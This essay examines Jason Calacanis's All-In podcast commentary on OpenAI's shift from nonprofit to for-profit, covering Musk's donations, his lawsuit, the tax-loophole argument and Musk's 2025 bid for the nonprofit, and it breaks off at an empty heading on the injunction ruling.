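# Jason Calacanis on OpenAI's nonprofit origins, for-profit conversion and Musk's lawsuit

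## OpenAI's structure and Calacanis's ties to both sides

Jason Calacanis is an American investor who backs technology companies at a very early stage. He moderates All-In, a weekly podcast on technology, business and politics that he hosts with Chamath Palihapitiya, David Sacks and David Friedberg. Since 2024 he has commented on the show about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its change from a nonprofit research lab into a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money, sued over that change in 2024 and lost before a jury in May 2026. Calacanis has known both Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for years.

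Most of the dispute depends on what kind of organisation OpenAI was when Musk gave it money and what it became in 2019.

### The nonprofit of 2015

Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several other researchers and engineers started OpenAI in December 2015. The launch post, *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), described a lab that would work for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk and Altman were its co-chairs. According to the post, donors including Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services had together committed $1 billion.

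The binding terms are in the certificate of incorporation that the founders filed in Delaware, a copy of which accompanies OpenAI's California charity registration, *Initial Registration Form* (2017). Under the certificate, OpenAI has no capital stock. It must always use its property for charitable purposes, and no director, officer or other private person may benefit from its income or assets. If it closes, whatever remains after paying its debts goes to another charity or to a government for public use. The wording on openness gives OpenAI a good deal of discretion, since it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

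A nonprofit cannot sell shares because a share is a claim on a company's profits and on whatever is left when the company closes, and a nonprofit has already committed both to its purpose. It can take donations, borrow, and charge for its work. It can also own a company that has investors, as OpenAI eventually did.

The charity also owned the technology at first. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, OpenAI said it would regularly share its research with the public and intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed, according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

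### The capped-profit company of 2019

Donations fell far short of the billion. OpenAI's tax filings show about $133.2 million in contributions between 2016 and 2020. OpenAI (2025) gave this figure in its motion for summary judgment, a request that the judge decide Musk's case without a trial. By 2017 the founders agreed that they needed more money than donations would supply, but they could not agree on how to raise it or who would be in control. Musk left the board in February 2018.

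In March 2019 OpenAI announced a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. It was a limited partnership. The nonprofit, as general partner, made the decisions, while investors and employees, as limited partners, shared in the profits without running the business. According to OpenAI (2019), each limited partner could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

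The first round of investors had their returns capped at 100 times their investment. TechCrunch, covering the announcement, calculated that the cap on a $10 million investment would take effect only once it had returned $1 billion. The investor would keep everything up to that amount, and the nonprofit would get the rest. If the investment returned $1.5 billion, for example, the nonprofit would get $500 million. TechCrunch's reporter thought a cap of 10 or 20 times might have worked as well, and could see why some people considered the structure "limited" in name only.

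The 100-fold cap applied only to investors in the first round, which included Khosla Ventures and a charitable foundation but not Microsoft, as Fortune (2019) reported that July. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor separately. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, records Altman saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". Microsoft's contracts support this. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over Musk's case in Oakland, described them in a January 2026 ruling, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion, or 20 times its money, on the $1 billion it agreed to invest in 2019. The cap was $12 billion on the next $2 billion, in 2021, and initially $60 billion on the $10 billion of 2023, both six times the investment. The 2023 cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025.

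Even at lower multiples, the much larger investments could still earn investors a great deal of money. An OpenAI representative testified that the partnership's overall profit cap was "north of $250 billion", and investors had to reach it before the nonprofit shared in what was left. According to the same testimony, OpenAI moved all of its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property that the nonprofit had developed into the new company. From 2019, then, the charity had control and a claim on far-off profits above the cap, while nearly everything else that made up OpenAI was in a business with investors. Musk was not an investor, and that March he asked Altman to make it explicit that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.

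OpenAI already had a for-profit business five years before the 2024 plan that set off most of the public argument. Under that plan, the business would become a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit no longer controlled. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with ordinary shares and no cap on returns unless it chooses one. Its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests.

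### What Musk gave

The best figure for Musk's contributions to OpenAI is about $38 million. Gonzalez Rogers treated it as undisputed, and Musk accepted it under oath in April 2026, telling the jury, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight* gives the same total in its report on the next day's hearing, when Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's personal money, testified.

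Of that, $12.7 million paid the rent on OpenAI's offices from September 2016 to September 2020, with just under $10 million of it coming after he had left the board. The remaining $25 million or so is about equal to five of the $5 million quarterly payments he made in 2016 and 2017.

Larger numbers have circulated for years, several of them from Musk:

- **$100 million.** In March 2023 Musk tweeted that he had donated about this much, as Fortune (2023) reported.
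- **$50 million.** By May 2023 he had cut his claim to this, according to The Tribune's *Musk never donated $100 mn to ChatGPT developer OpenAI*, an article about a separate report that could trace only about $15 million to him. This is the figure that speakers on All-In repeated. It is about a third too high.
- **$44 million.** Varona (2025), in *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, used "over $44 million" when covering an early ruling in the case. OpenAI's public reply to Musk's first lawsuit fits with that: OpenAI put his donations at less than $45 million and those of everyone else at more than $90 million.

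It is unclear why the figure in the case fell from $44 million to $38 million, but the difference matters little to the argument. Either way, Musk gave around 30 percent of the donations OpenAI received in its first five years, which makes him a very important donor but far from the only one.

The 2015 post credited the $1 billion commitment to the whole group of donors, though Bloomberg described it as Musk's own. Musk does seem to have wanted the larger figure. In an email that OpenAI later published, he told the others that $100 million would sound "hopeless". At trial, OpenAI's lawyer pressed him on having given far less than $1 billion. Musk answered that he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, and that OpenAI would not exist without him.

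Musk gave little of the money directly to OpenAI. While the lab waited for its tax exemption, he gave through YC.org, its fiscal sponsor (an existing charity that accepts deductible donations for a project without its own exemption). After that, he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes the tax deduction immediately and gives up ownership of the money, keeping only the right to advise on which charity should receive it.

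### Who can hold a charity to its purpose

Donating to a charity does not ordinarily give the donor control over it. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, compared a donor to a parent who cannot choose a grown child's career. Tewari told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a nonprofit from converting.

A donor who wants more than that can make a restricted gift, which comes with legally binding terms on how the charity may use it. OpenAI's lawyers relied on the US tax authority's definition, under which a restriction must be more specific than the limits already in the charity's founding documents. A gift can also create a charitable trust, a legal duty to hold property for a particular charitable purpose. This requires an intention to create the trust, property to put in it, and a charitable purpose. Gonzalez Rogers used the textbook example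 of a hospital, where money given for its general purposes creates no trust but money given to support medical research does.

Musk said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI replied that these were simply its published aims, which applied to every donor's gift. It also said its tax filings had reported no restricted gifts, and that Musk could have read them but never objected. That seems to me a serious point, since an unwritten condition is hard to distinguish from a hope. The judge did not think OpenAI's arguments settled the matter. She reasoned that a gift for medical research can create a trust even when it goes to a research hospital, which already does that work. Whether Musk had in fact attached his conditions was a question for trial.

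Even a donor with a valid trust needs standing, the right to bring that particular claim in court. The state attorney general usually enforces such trusts, because a charity exists for the public and the attorney general acts on the public's behalf. OpenAI answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. California's attorney general refused Musk permission to sue in the state's name. Critics of the 2024 plan who had no standing of their own also turned to the attorneys general. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that ending the nonprofit's control would threaten its charitable purpose. The office has real leverage. For example, OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the new corporation's board to consider only the mission when it decides questions of safety and security.

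In 2024, it was less clear than either side suggested whether a donor could sue as well. In 1964 the California Supreme Court had allowed suits by people with a "special interest" in a charitable trust, such as its trustees, partly because an attorney general cannot watch every charity. The Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the law that American judges rely on heavily, at that time excluded the person who set up the trust from those who could sue, but the current version includes that person. OpenAI argued that California had never adopted the change, and that Musk had given up his legal interest anyway when he paid the donor-advised funds and took the tax benefit. Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in January 2026, nearly two years after Musk first sued.

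### Calacanis, Altman and Musk

Calacanis worked in publishing before he became an investor. He co-founded Weblogs, Inc., a blog network that AOL bought in 2005, and later became known for investing early in Uber. He also hosts *This Week in Startups*, a podcast for founders. He has spent his career around companies that raise money by selling shares, and he tends to judge OpenAI as an investor would, by asking who put money in and what they got for it.

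When Altman came on All-In in May 2024, Calacanis said that he had known him for almost 20 years and that both had been in the first class of Sequoia scouts. Sequoia Capital is a large venture capital firm, and its scouts are founders and other well-connected people who invest small amounts of the firm's money in start-ups in return for a share of any gains. This shared history does not make the two men business partners.

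Calacanis's relationship with Musk is closer and better documented. In text messages made public in Twitter's 2022 lawsuit against Musk, Calacanis offered to serve as a director or adviser if Musk bought the company. He also began gathering investors' money for the purchase, until Musk complained that he was exploiting their friendship and asked him to stop. After the sale closed that autumn, Calacanis was among the friends who helped Musk at Twitter's offices.

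His potential financial gain is much harder to determine. No reliable source shows that he held a stake in xAI, the AI company Musk founded in 2023, in Musk's other businesses, or in OpenAI's other competitors. This is only weak evidence that he had none, because early-stage investors hold small stakes in many private companies and seldom publish a list.

The rest of the panel was not neutral either. Sacks is also a friend of Musk, worked with him at PayPal, and helped at Twitter in the same weeks as Calacanis. When the four hosts discussed Musk's case against Altman, at least two of them were talking about a friend, and Calacanis had also known Altman for most of Altman's career. Several transcripts of the show do not name the speaker, so readers need the recording to tell whether Calacanis or another host said a given line.

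## The first lawsuit and the tax argument, March to May 2024

On 29 February 2024 Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in a California state court in San Francisco. In his *Complaint*, Musk (2024) said that he, Altman and Brockman had made a "Founding Agreement" in 2015 that OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of humanity. AGI is roughly AI that can do as wide a range of tasks as a person. They had also agreed, he said, that OpenAI would be open source, meaning that it would publish its technology for anyone to use unless safety was a reason not to.

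Musk relied on OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and on emails, rather than on a signed contract with that name. In one email from June 2015, Altman proposed a lab whose technology a foundation would own and use "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." Musk's five claims were breach of contract, promissory estoppel (a rule that can make a promise binding without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it), breach of fiduciary duty, unfair business practices, and a demand for an account of how OpenAI had used the donations.

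Musk dated the breach to 2023, when OpenAI kept the design of GPT-4 secret and, he said, licensed the model exclusively to Microsoft. He did not object to the capped-profit company of 2019 itself, and said that OpenAI had originally set it up "to facilitate and fund" the nonprofit's mission. He wanted the court to make OpenAI keep publishing its research, and to stop it from using the nonprofit's assets to enrich Altman, Brockman or Microsoft. He also asked for a ruling that GPT-4 was already AGI. Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI, so the ruling would have put GPT-4 outside it. Musk also sought damages, which he promised to give to charity, but he did not ask for shares in OpenAI.

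### What the hosts argued in episode 169

The lawsuit took up most of the first 37 minutes of the All-In Podcast's *E169*, released on 8 March 2024. Sacks said he had not read the court filings and knew about the case from Twitter. Calacanis had asked on Twitter to hear from anyone who knew of similar structures, and had talked to a couple of people about two of them.

Calacanis objected mainly to what had happened to the nonprofit's work. He argued that its employees had developed the technology at a tax-exempt organisation that promised to share it, and that OpenAI had then moved the employees and the intellectual property into a company, closed the code and handed out equity, about $2 billion of which employees had since sold. At one point he said they had "basically stolen" the technology to enrich themselves. Sacks thought "stolen" was too harsh a word for people who had created something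 incredible. Calacanis then said that he was giving the most cynical interpretation and that the truth might lie between that and the most benign one.

He was right about the transfer, as an OpenAI representative later confirmed in testimony. Whether it took anything from the charity depends on what the property was worth in 2019 and what the nonprofit got for it. Friedberg made roughly this point on the show, saying that most of the intellectual property OpenAI held by 2024 dated from after the company was created, so the question was whether the company had given fair value at the time. GPT-3 and GPT-4 both came later, which supports him.

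Calacanis objected more to OpenAI's secrecy than to its employees' equity. If OpenAI had stayed open source and the employees had still taken their $2 billion, he said, he would "not have much of a problem with it". He used an expletive to dismiss the idea that the code was too dangerous to release, and pointed out that Apple and Meta, both for-profit companies, published open-source software. He accepted that OpenAI had needed money for servers but thought it could have raised the money without closing the models.

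Friedberg replied that OpenAI had closed its models to attract investors, who needed some prospect of a return. His argument was the stronger one, because Apple and Meta can pay for open-source work with profits from other products, and OpenAI had no other products. Neither man was quite right about the founding documents. Friedberg doubted that open-source models were part of the mission at all, while Calacanis treated openness as an unconditional promise. The certificate commits OpenAI only to seek openness "when applicable".

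Of the other two hosts, Sacks concentrated on what OpenAI's founders had told Musk. Musk had given the money to keep one powerful technology company from controlling AI, and now saw Microsoft in the position he had feared Google would hold. Sacks also advised founders to "never innovate on structure", because unusual legal forms create legal problems. Palihapitiya thought the tax question mattered much more than Musk's feelings. The hosts also guessed what share of an ordinary start-up Musk's money would have bought, and some of them said half or more, though Musk had not asked the court for a stake.

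None of them defended Musk's claim about GPT-4. Friedberg said nobody had achieved general intelligence, and no one disagreed. They do not seem to have noticed that this contradicted one of the main declarations Musk wanted from the court.

### The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation and Mozilla

Friedberg defended OpenAI's structure with the example of a charity where his sister works. By his account, the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation realised it needed private capital to find a drug for the disease. In 2000 it put $40 million into Aurora Biosciences, which the drug company Vertex later acquired, and it then invested another $60 million. The resulting drug won approval in 2012. The foundation then sold its rights for $3.3 billion, 33 times what it had put in.

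Calacanis replied that the foundation had not discovered the drug itself, whereas OpenAI had moved its own staff and inventions into the company. The difference is real because the foundation put a known amount of cash into an independent business, while OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company that received its property, so no outside buyer tested the price. One host on the show estimated the nonprofit's stake at 5 to 20 percent, but a claim on profits above the investors' caps is hard to express as a percentage.

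Calacanis preferred two other comparisons, to Samasource and to the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. He said Mozilla "did this" too, but cleanly. Both organisations had a nonprofit and a for-profit arm with separate boards. Mozilla's employees got somewhat higher salaries in place of equity, and the money the business earned from Google advertising went back to the foundation. Even so, he said, the US tax authority, the IRS, had investigated Mozilla for years, and he expected the IRS to have "a field day" with OpenAI.

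The Mozilla Foundation did set up a taxable subsidiary, but it still owns it, so Mozilla is not a precedent for a nonprofit that gives up its business. The example does support Calacanis's narrower point that a charity can run a commercial company without giving employees equity. However, Mozilla could afford to do so because, by his account, it was earning hundreds of millions of dollars a year from advertising, and OpenAI had no comparable income in 2019.

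The Mozilla example does little to support Calacanis's prediction that employee share sales would get OpenAI into trouble with the IRS. As he told the story, the IRS investigated Mozilla because it thought Mozilla should pay tax on its advertising income, and none of Mozilla's employees had taken any of the money.

### The tax argument

The claim that OpenAI had found a tax loophole came from Musk's complaint. Calacanis repeated it at the start of the episode as "an interesting point", and Sacks and Palihapitiya developed it. It goes like this:

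1. A start-up begins as a charity. Its backers deduct their donations from their taxable income, which Musk said gave them back about 50 cents of every dollar.
2. The charity pays no income tax, so it can spend more on research than its rivals can.
3. Once the technology works, the founders move it into a for-profit company, or turn the whole organisation into one.
4. The company's owners keep the profits, and other start-ups have to copy the method to keep up.

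Musk compared this to a basketball game in which the other team's baskets count double. Palihapitiya called it a "gaping loophole" that the courts would have to deal with, whatever the emails between Musk and OpenAI showed. The argument came up again on All-In on 27 September 2024, when OpenAI's planned conversion was in the news, and a co-host called the method a "great hack on the tax code".

Nonprofit status saved OpenAI little income tax. Companies pay income tax on profits, and a young research company usually has none. Money that investors pay for new shares is not taxable income either, so an OpenAI that had sold shares from the beginning would have owed little or nothing in its early years. It could also have used its early losses to reduce later tax bills. Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman’s OpenAI comes out swinging against ‘incoherent’ and ‘frivolous’ Elon Musk*, made this point using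 the example of Musk's company Tesla, which had just booked a one-off gain of $5.9 billion because it could use past losses in this way.

The tax deduction for donors is a public subsidy, but a donor gets no shares. Someone who gives $10 million and saves $5 million in tax is still $5 million worse off and owns nothing, while an investor who pays $10 million for shares owns part of a company. Musk himself gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars and had no financial interest in it, which contradicts his statement that backers using the OpenAI method would get the same "for profit" upside as ordinary investors.

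Donors could profit if the charity later let them have its technology cheaply. Charity law is meant to prevent this by requiring a charity to receive fair value for any assets it transfers. What it receives is also charitable property, so if the price is fair, the public's subsidy stays with the charity.

The price is therefore the part most open to challenge. A fair price for unproven technology can be low, and it may look absurd a few years later. Palihapitiya gave a good example from his time at Facebook, which moved much of its intellectual property to Ireland for a payment. He said that as the company's value became clear, the payment no longer looked correct, and the IRS sued. If there was a problem with OpenAI's 2019 transfer, it was probably that the price was too low, and employees and later investors stood to gain. That makes Calacanis's complaint about employee equity more plausible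 than the general claim about a loophole, though he offered no valuation to support it.

Friedberg replied to the tax argument by saying that if the approach worked, everyone would use it. This doesn't prove the argument wrong, because a new approach takes time to spread, but it is consistent with the drawbacks of OpenAI's structure, which capped investors' returns, left its chief executive without equity and allowed a nonprofit board to fire him. Sacks himself had described these arrangements as a source of trouble in episode 169, so it is hard to see why other founders would rush to copy them.

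### The emails OpenAI published

OpenAI had answered Musk on 5 March, three days before the episode came out, by publishing some of his old emails. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (2024) that the company was using the emails to show that he had supported a for-profit business and wanted it to raise billions.

According to OpenAI, it and Musk decided in late 2017 that the next step was to create a for-profit entity. Musk wanted a majority of the equity, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. He withheld funding during the talks, and Reid Hoffman, another backer, covered salaries and running costs. Musk later suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla. In December 2018, after leaving the board, he told OpenAI that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI added in a later timeline that Musk had created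 a public benefit corporation named Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. in September 2017.

OpenAI chose what to publish in its March post, and the post's account of Musk's demands for control is OpenAI's own. Musk's complaint quoted a different email from 2017, in which he told the others to leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit" and said he would stop funding them until they committed to staying. The two accounts are compatible. Musk seems to have been willing to accept a for-profit company if he controlled it, and to have insisted on the nonprofit when he could not get that control. This badly weakens the claim that the nonprofit form was a fixed condition from the start, but it does not show that he agreed to the later deals with Microsoft.

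Calacanis left the emails out of his opening summary of the case. Sacks brought them up and doubted that they were the "smoking gun" OpenAI thought they were. Friedberg then complained that the others were ignoring them, and gave Musk "extraordinary credit" for having seen how much capital OpenAI would need. One host, not named in the transcript, called the emails cherry-picked, a reasonable caution. Calacanis did not dispute what Musk had written about money. He conceded that OpenAI needed capital and returned to his argument that it should have stayed open.

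But in one of the emails, Sutskever had told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup." This exchange is the best evidence against Calacanis's view of the case, because it shows that Musk accepted in advance the change that Calacanis thought had betrayed the mission. The All-In Podcast linked to OpenAI's post in the episode notes, but neither Calacanis nor his co-hosts mentioned the exchange or Musk's attempt to take control.

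### Altman's interview in May

Two months later, Altman appeared on the All-In Podcast (*In conversation with Sam Altman*, May 2024). Calacanis asked him why OpenAI had gone from saying AI was too important for one company to own to saying it was too dangerous for others to see. He said a cynic would call this "a capitalistic move", which was much milder than what he had said in March.

Altman did not really explain the decision. He said that OpenAI had released ChatGPT because it wanted the world to see the technology, and that a free version without advertising gave many people access to it. He added that the founders had no idea when OpenAI began that they would ever make a product, and that he expected its strategy to change many more times. Calacanis did not follow up. Earlier in the interview, Altman had told Palihapitiya that open and closed models both had a role, and that OpenAI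 would release more open-source work.

Palihapitiya and Sacks asked the questions about Altman's own equity. Altman said he had none because most board members had to have no financial stake, and because he had not felt he needed the money. That rule did not by itself exclude him, since it allowed a minority of members to have a stake. Altman said he now wished he had taken some equity so that he would never have to answer the question.

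Calacanis asked Altman about side deals, listing his work with the designer Jony Ive on a device, his investment in the hardware start-up Humane and his reported plan to raise $7 trillion for chip factories. He asked whether the nonprofit directors had fired Altman in November 2023 because they did not trust him to keep such opportunities inside OpenAI. It was a good question, since a chief executive without shares in the main business has more reason to look for profits in related ventures. Altman said that device or chip companies would not be his personal projects and that OpenAI would get the equity, but he did not say whether the directors' distrust was the reason they fired him.

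After Altman left, Calacanis called this breaking news and told his co-hosts that "all those projects" were part of OpenAI. His claim went further than Altman's remarks, which were about possible device and chip companies that OpenAI had yet to announce and did not mention Humane.

In March Calacanis had also told his co-hosts that, on paper, Altman was the sole owner of OpenAI's venture fund, which OpenAI attributed to a clerical error. In the part of the interview where he asked about side deals, he did not ask about the fund, what the nonprofit had received for its technology in 2019, or the employees' $2 billion in share sales, which had been central to his case against OpenAI two months before.

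## The plan to end nonprofit control, September 2024 to May 2025

Musk dropped his state lawsuit in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court that August. By then OpenAI was planning a much bigger change than the one he had first sued over. In mid-September Reuters reported that OpenAI was raising money at a $150 billion valuation, which depended on a new corporate structure with no cap on investors' returns. Later that month, news outlets reported that the business would become a public benefit corporation, that the nonprofit would keep only a minority of the shares, and that Altman would receive equity for the first time. Bloomberg put his share at 7 percent, which would have been worth about $10.5 billion.

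Under this plan the nonprofit would give up control of the business, including the power to fire the chief executive, which it had used in November 2023. It would also give up its claim on all profits above the investors' caps, and would get ordinary shares in return. The 2019 transfer had also raised the question of whether the nonprofit was getting a fair price, but the property was now worth tens of billions of dollars.

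### The episode of 27 September 2024

The All-In (2024) episode of 27 September opened with a mock memorial for people who had left OpenAI. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had announced her departure two days earlier. The hosts also joked about Altman's May 2023 testimony to the US Senate that he had no equity in the company. The joke was fair, but a grant of shares in 2024 would not have made the testimony false. According to OpenAI's page on its structure, which the show linked to, Altman held no equity directly and had only a small indirect interest through a fund run by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to lead.

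The segment on the conversion lasted about nine minutes. In it, Calacanis proposed that Musk should get the same 7 percent as Altman.

Altman never received the 7 percent on which Calacanis had based Musk's proposed share. He told employees that week that there was no plan to give him a giant stake, and he got no shares in the October 2025 recapitalisation. The argument behind Calacanis's proposal doesn't depend on Altman, though, because OpenAI's employees and investors did hold valuable equity.

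### Did OpenAI owe Musk shares?

Sacks gave the fullest version of that argument on the show. It has four steps:

1. Musk gave OpenAI money on the understanding that it would stay a nonprofit.
2. OpenAI then changed its purpose and became a business run for profit.
3. Other people gained shares in that business.
4. OpenAI therefore owes Musk some shares too.

The third step is true, and it gives the argument most of its force. It does seem unfair for someone who paid for the early work to end up with nothing while people who arrived later become rich.

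Evidence for the first step came out long after the episode. At a meeting in November 2017, Brockman and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘He wanted to be CEO’*, quotes private notes in which Brockman wrote afterwards that Musk could correctly say "we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit company. The notes are damaging, but only Musk's gifts after the meeting could have depended on that assurance. Those gifts came to roughly $10 million of his $38 million, and most of the $10 million was rent. For the earlier money, Musk needed to show a promise from 2015 or 2016, and his own interest in a for-profit company in 2017 is evidence against one.

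Suppose, though, that Musk did have such an understanding. There are still three good replies to the claim that he should get shares.

OpenAI says it offered Musk a chance to invest in the for-profit arm and he declined. He had also asked Altman in 2019 to make clear that he had no financial interest in it. Someone who turns down shares when they are risky has a weak claim to them once they are valuable. Musk's defenders can reasonably answer that he declined because he objected to the for-profit arm on principle. But that objection is a reason to enforce the principle, and he would abandon it by taking shares.

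Donors also don't get equity in return for a gift. Sam Brunson, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, told Lichtenberg that donors usually have no recourse unless the charity committed fraud by lying to them at the time of the gift. Even then, the natural remedy is to return the gift. It is much harder to justify also giving the donor the profits of an investment they never made.

Vinod Khosla, another early backer, was an investor from the beginning, not a donor who got shares. His firm put in $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, and he told Fortune that the bet looked so foolhardy that he sent his own investors a letter of apology. Lazarus (2026), in *OpenAI's original VC bet*, attributes the deal to Musk's failure to deliver a pledged $1 billion. Khosla admits that his account of Musk's motives is second-hand, but there is no doubt that Khosla bought equity and Musk did not.

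The two cases also provide a rough benchmark for Calacanis's proposal. Khosla's $50 million bought about 5 percent of the company, before later investors diluted it. On the same terms, Musk's $38 million would have bought a little under 4 percent. The 100-fold cap on first-round investors' returns would have limited him to $3.8 billion, or about 2.5 percent of a company worth $150 billion. The 7 percent Calacanis proposed would have been worth around 275 times what Musk gave. Musk gave his money earlier than Khosla, when OpenAI was little more than an idea. An investor could argue that the added risk deserved a better price, but Musk had donated the money.

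The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the hosts' tax argument, which came up again in this episode. If OpenAI had given Musk 7 percent in recognition of his donations, a donor would for the first time have had both the tax deduction and a share of the company.

The last reply is that if OpenAI's directors betrayed a charitable purpose, the loss fell on the charity and the public it was meant to serve. The remedy is to give the charity back its control, or to pay it properly for what it gave up. Giving shares to Musk would do neither. If the shares came out of the nonprofit's stake, the charity would be worse off, and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation forbids using its assets to benefit a private person. By the time of the trial, Musk himself wanted any award to go to the nonprofit.

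The complaint that Musk was cheated as a donor is separate from the complaint that OpenAI betrayed its mission, and either could be remedied without the other. Musk could have received $10 billion in shares while OpenAI kept its models secret and shed its nonprofit board. OpenAI could also have published everything and stayed under full nonprofit control without giving Musk anything. In March Calacanis had mostly complained about the mission, but in September he pressed the donor's complaint, which was weaker and made the dispute sound like a disagreement between founders over how to divide a company.

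The confusion is common. Even Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?*, a business school's overview of the conversion, calls Musk an "early OpenAI investor".

### Meta's letter and the "poison pill"

In December 2024 Meta wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asking him to stop the conversion. Meta repeated the flawed tax argument from Musk's first complaint, warning that other start-ups would also begin as charities. Meta also told Bonta that Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who had joined his lawsuit, were well placed to represent the public interest.

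Meta competes with OpenAI and would have gained if OpenAI had trouble raising money. The letter could still be right, and a large company's opposition probably made the issue harder for Bonta's office to ignore. But Meta had no claim of its own as a donor, and it did not become a party to Musk's case, although some later accounts say it did.

Calacanis covered the letter on All-In that month, calling OpenAI "closed AI" and using the word "supervillain". His criticism was closer to his March complaint than to his September one, and much less polite than his questions to Altman in May.

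In October OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, on terms that let the investors ask for their money back if the company did not convert within two years. Calacanis called this condition a poison pill. That term usually refers to a defence against a hostile takeover, in which a company arranges to issue cheap new shares to everyone except the bidder. OpenAI's condition was closer to a refund guarantee, but he was right about its effect. It made it expensive for the nonprofit's board to change its mind, because keeping the old structure could leave OpenAI owing billions of dollars that it was already spending on computers.

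OpenAI could also argue to the attorneys general that it had to convert or lose its funding, but it had agreed to the investment terms that made this true. A charity's directors shouldn't be able to justify giving up control by pointing to a penalty they accepted themselves.

### The plan OpenAI published

OpenAI set out its proposal on 27 December. The board was considering turning the business into a Delaware public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold shares (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI wrote in *Why OpenAI’s Structure Must Evolve To Advance Our Mission* that the new company would have ordinary stock and could raise money on "conventional terms". The nonprofit would run charitable projects in areas such as health care, education and science.

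Calacanis equated a benefit corporation with a "B Corp", which is a common mistake. B Lab, a private organisation, certifies companies as B Corps if they meet its social and environmental standards. A public benefit corporation is a legal form that a company adopts by putting a public purpose in its charter. Nobody audits the company first, and its legal duties are the same whether or not B Lab certifies it. Listeners who made the same mistake would have expected an outside body to check OpenAI's conduct.

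The legal duties are light. In a private Delaware company, only shareholders with at least 2 percent of the stock can sue to make the directors weigh the public purpose. Ann Lipton, a professor of corporate law, told Sherwood News that enforcement was "unbelievably weak" and that a company's behaviour would depend on what its investors would fund. The nonprofit would have had enough shares to sue, but the right to sue is a poor substitute for the power to replace the directors.

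Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofit law at UCLA, raised a different objection in 80,000 Hours' *Elon tries to crash OpenAI’s party*, a podcast interview from February 2025. OpenAI's certificate gave the nonprofit a specific purpose, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Grants for health care and education are a different purpose. According to Chan Loui, a charity can't redirect assets it already owns to a new purpose unless it shows that the old one has become illegal, impossible or impracticable, or that it has more assets than the old purpose needs. It must then choose a new purpose as close as possible to the old one.

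Chan Loui thought OpenAI's only plausible ground was impracticability. OpenAI could argue that investors refused to fund a company under nonprofit control, so the nonprofit could no longer pursue AGI. But this works only if the charity's purpose was to build AGI first. If the purpose was to make sure that AGI benefits everyone, a nonprofit could serve it by going more slowly or earning less. Even if nonprofit control had become impracticable, a foundation concerned with AI safety would have been a much closer replacement than one that funds health care.

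This is a stronger version of the mission complaint than any Calacanis made on the show. It doesn't depend on whether OpenAI promised to publish its code or on anything its founders told Musk.

### Musk's $97.4 billion bid

On 10 February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the OpenAI nonprofit, including its control of the business. The bid was more than twice the $30 billion to $40 billion that news reports had suggested the nonprofit would get under OpenAI's own plan. Altman replied "no thank you" on X, Musk's social network, and offered to buy X for a tenth of Musk's bid.

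The nonprofit's board, not Altman, had to decide on Musk's bid, and as Chan Loui pointed out to 80,000 Hours, it had to decide independently of the company Altman ran. The board could turn down a higher price if the sale would harm the mission or if it doubted that Musk had the money. But once OpenAI had proposed to pay the nonprofit for giving up control, the board could hardly ignore evidence of what someone else would pay. Chan Loui expected the bid to set a floor on the valuation.

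It is hard to tell how high that floor was. At the $157 billion valuation of October 2024, the bid implied that the nonprofit's interest was worth about 62 percent of the company. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, was by then discussing an investment at a valuation of $260 billion, at which the bid came to about 37 percent. Both figures are well above the 20 to 25 percent that $30 billion to $40 billion represented in October. Part of the difference is a premium for control. Chan Loui doubted that any sum could fully compensate the nonprofit, because its position inside a leading AI company was "in a way priceless".

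Unlike Calacanis's 7 percent, the bid would have sent the money to the charity, where it should go if OpenAI betrayed its mission. Musk also said that OpenAI should return to its original purpose, but there are good reasons to doubt that this was his only aim. GZERO Media reported that the group planned to merge OpenAI with Musk's xAI, which would have given a competitor control of the technology. Two days after the bid, Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw it if OpenAI's board stopped the conversion. The board unanimously rejected the offer on 14 February, but the bid still made it harder for OpenAI to convert cheaply.

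### The injunction ruling

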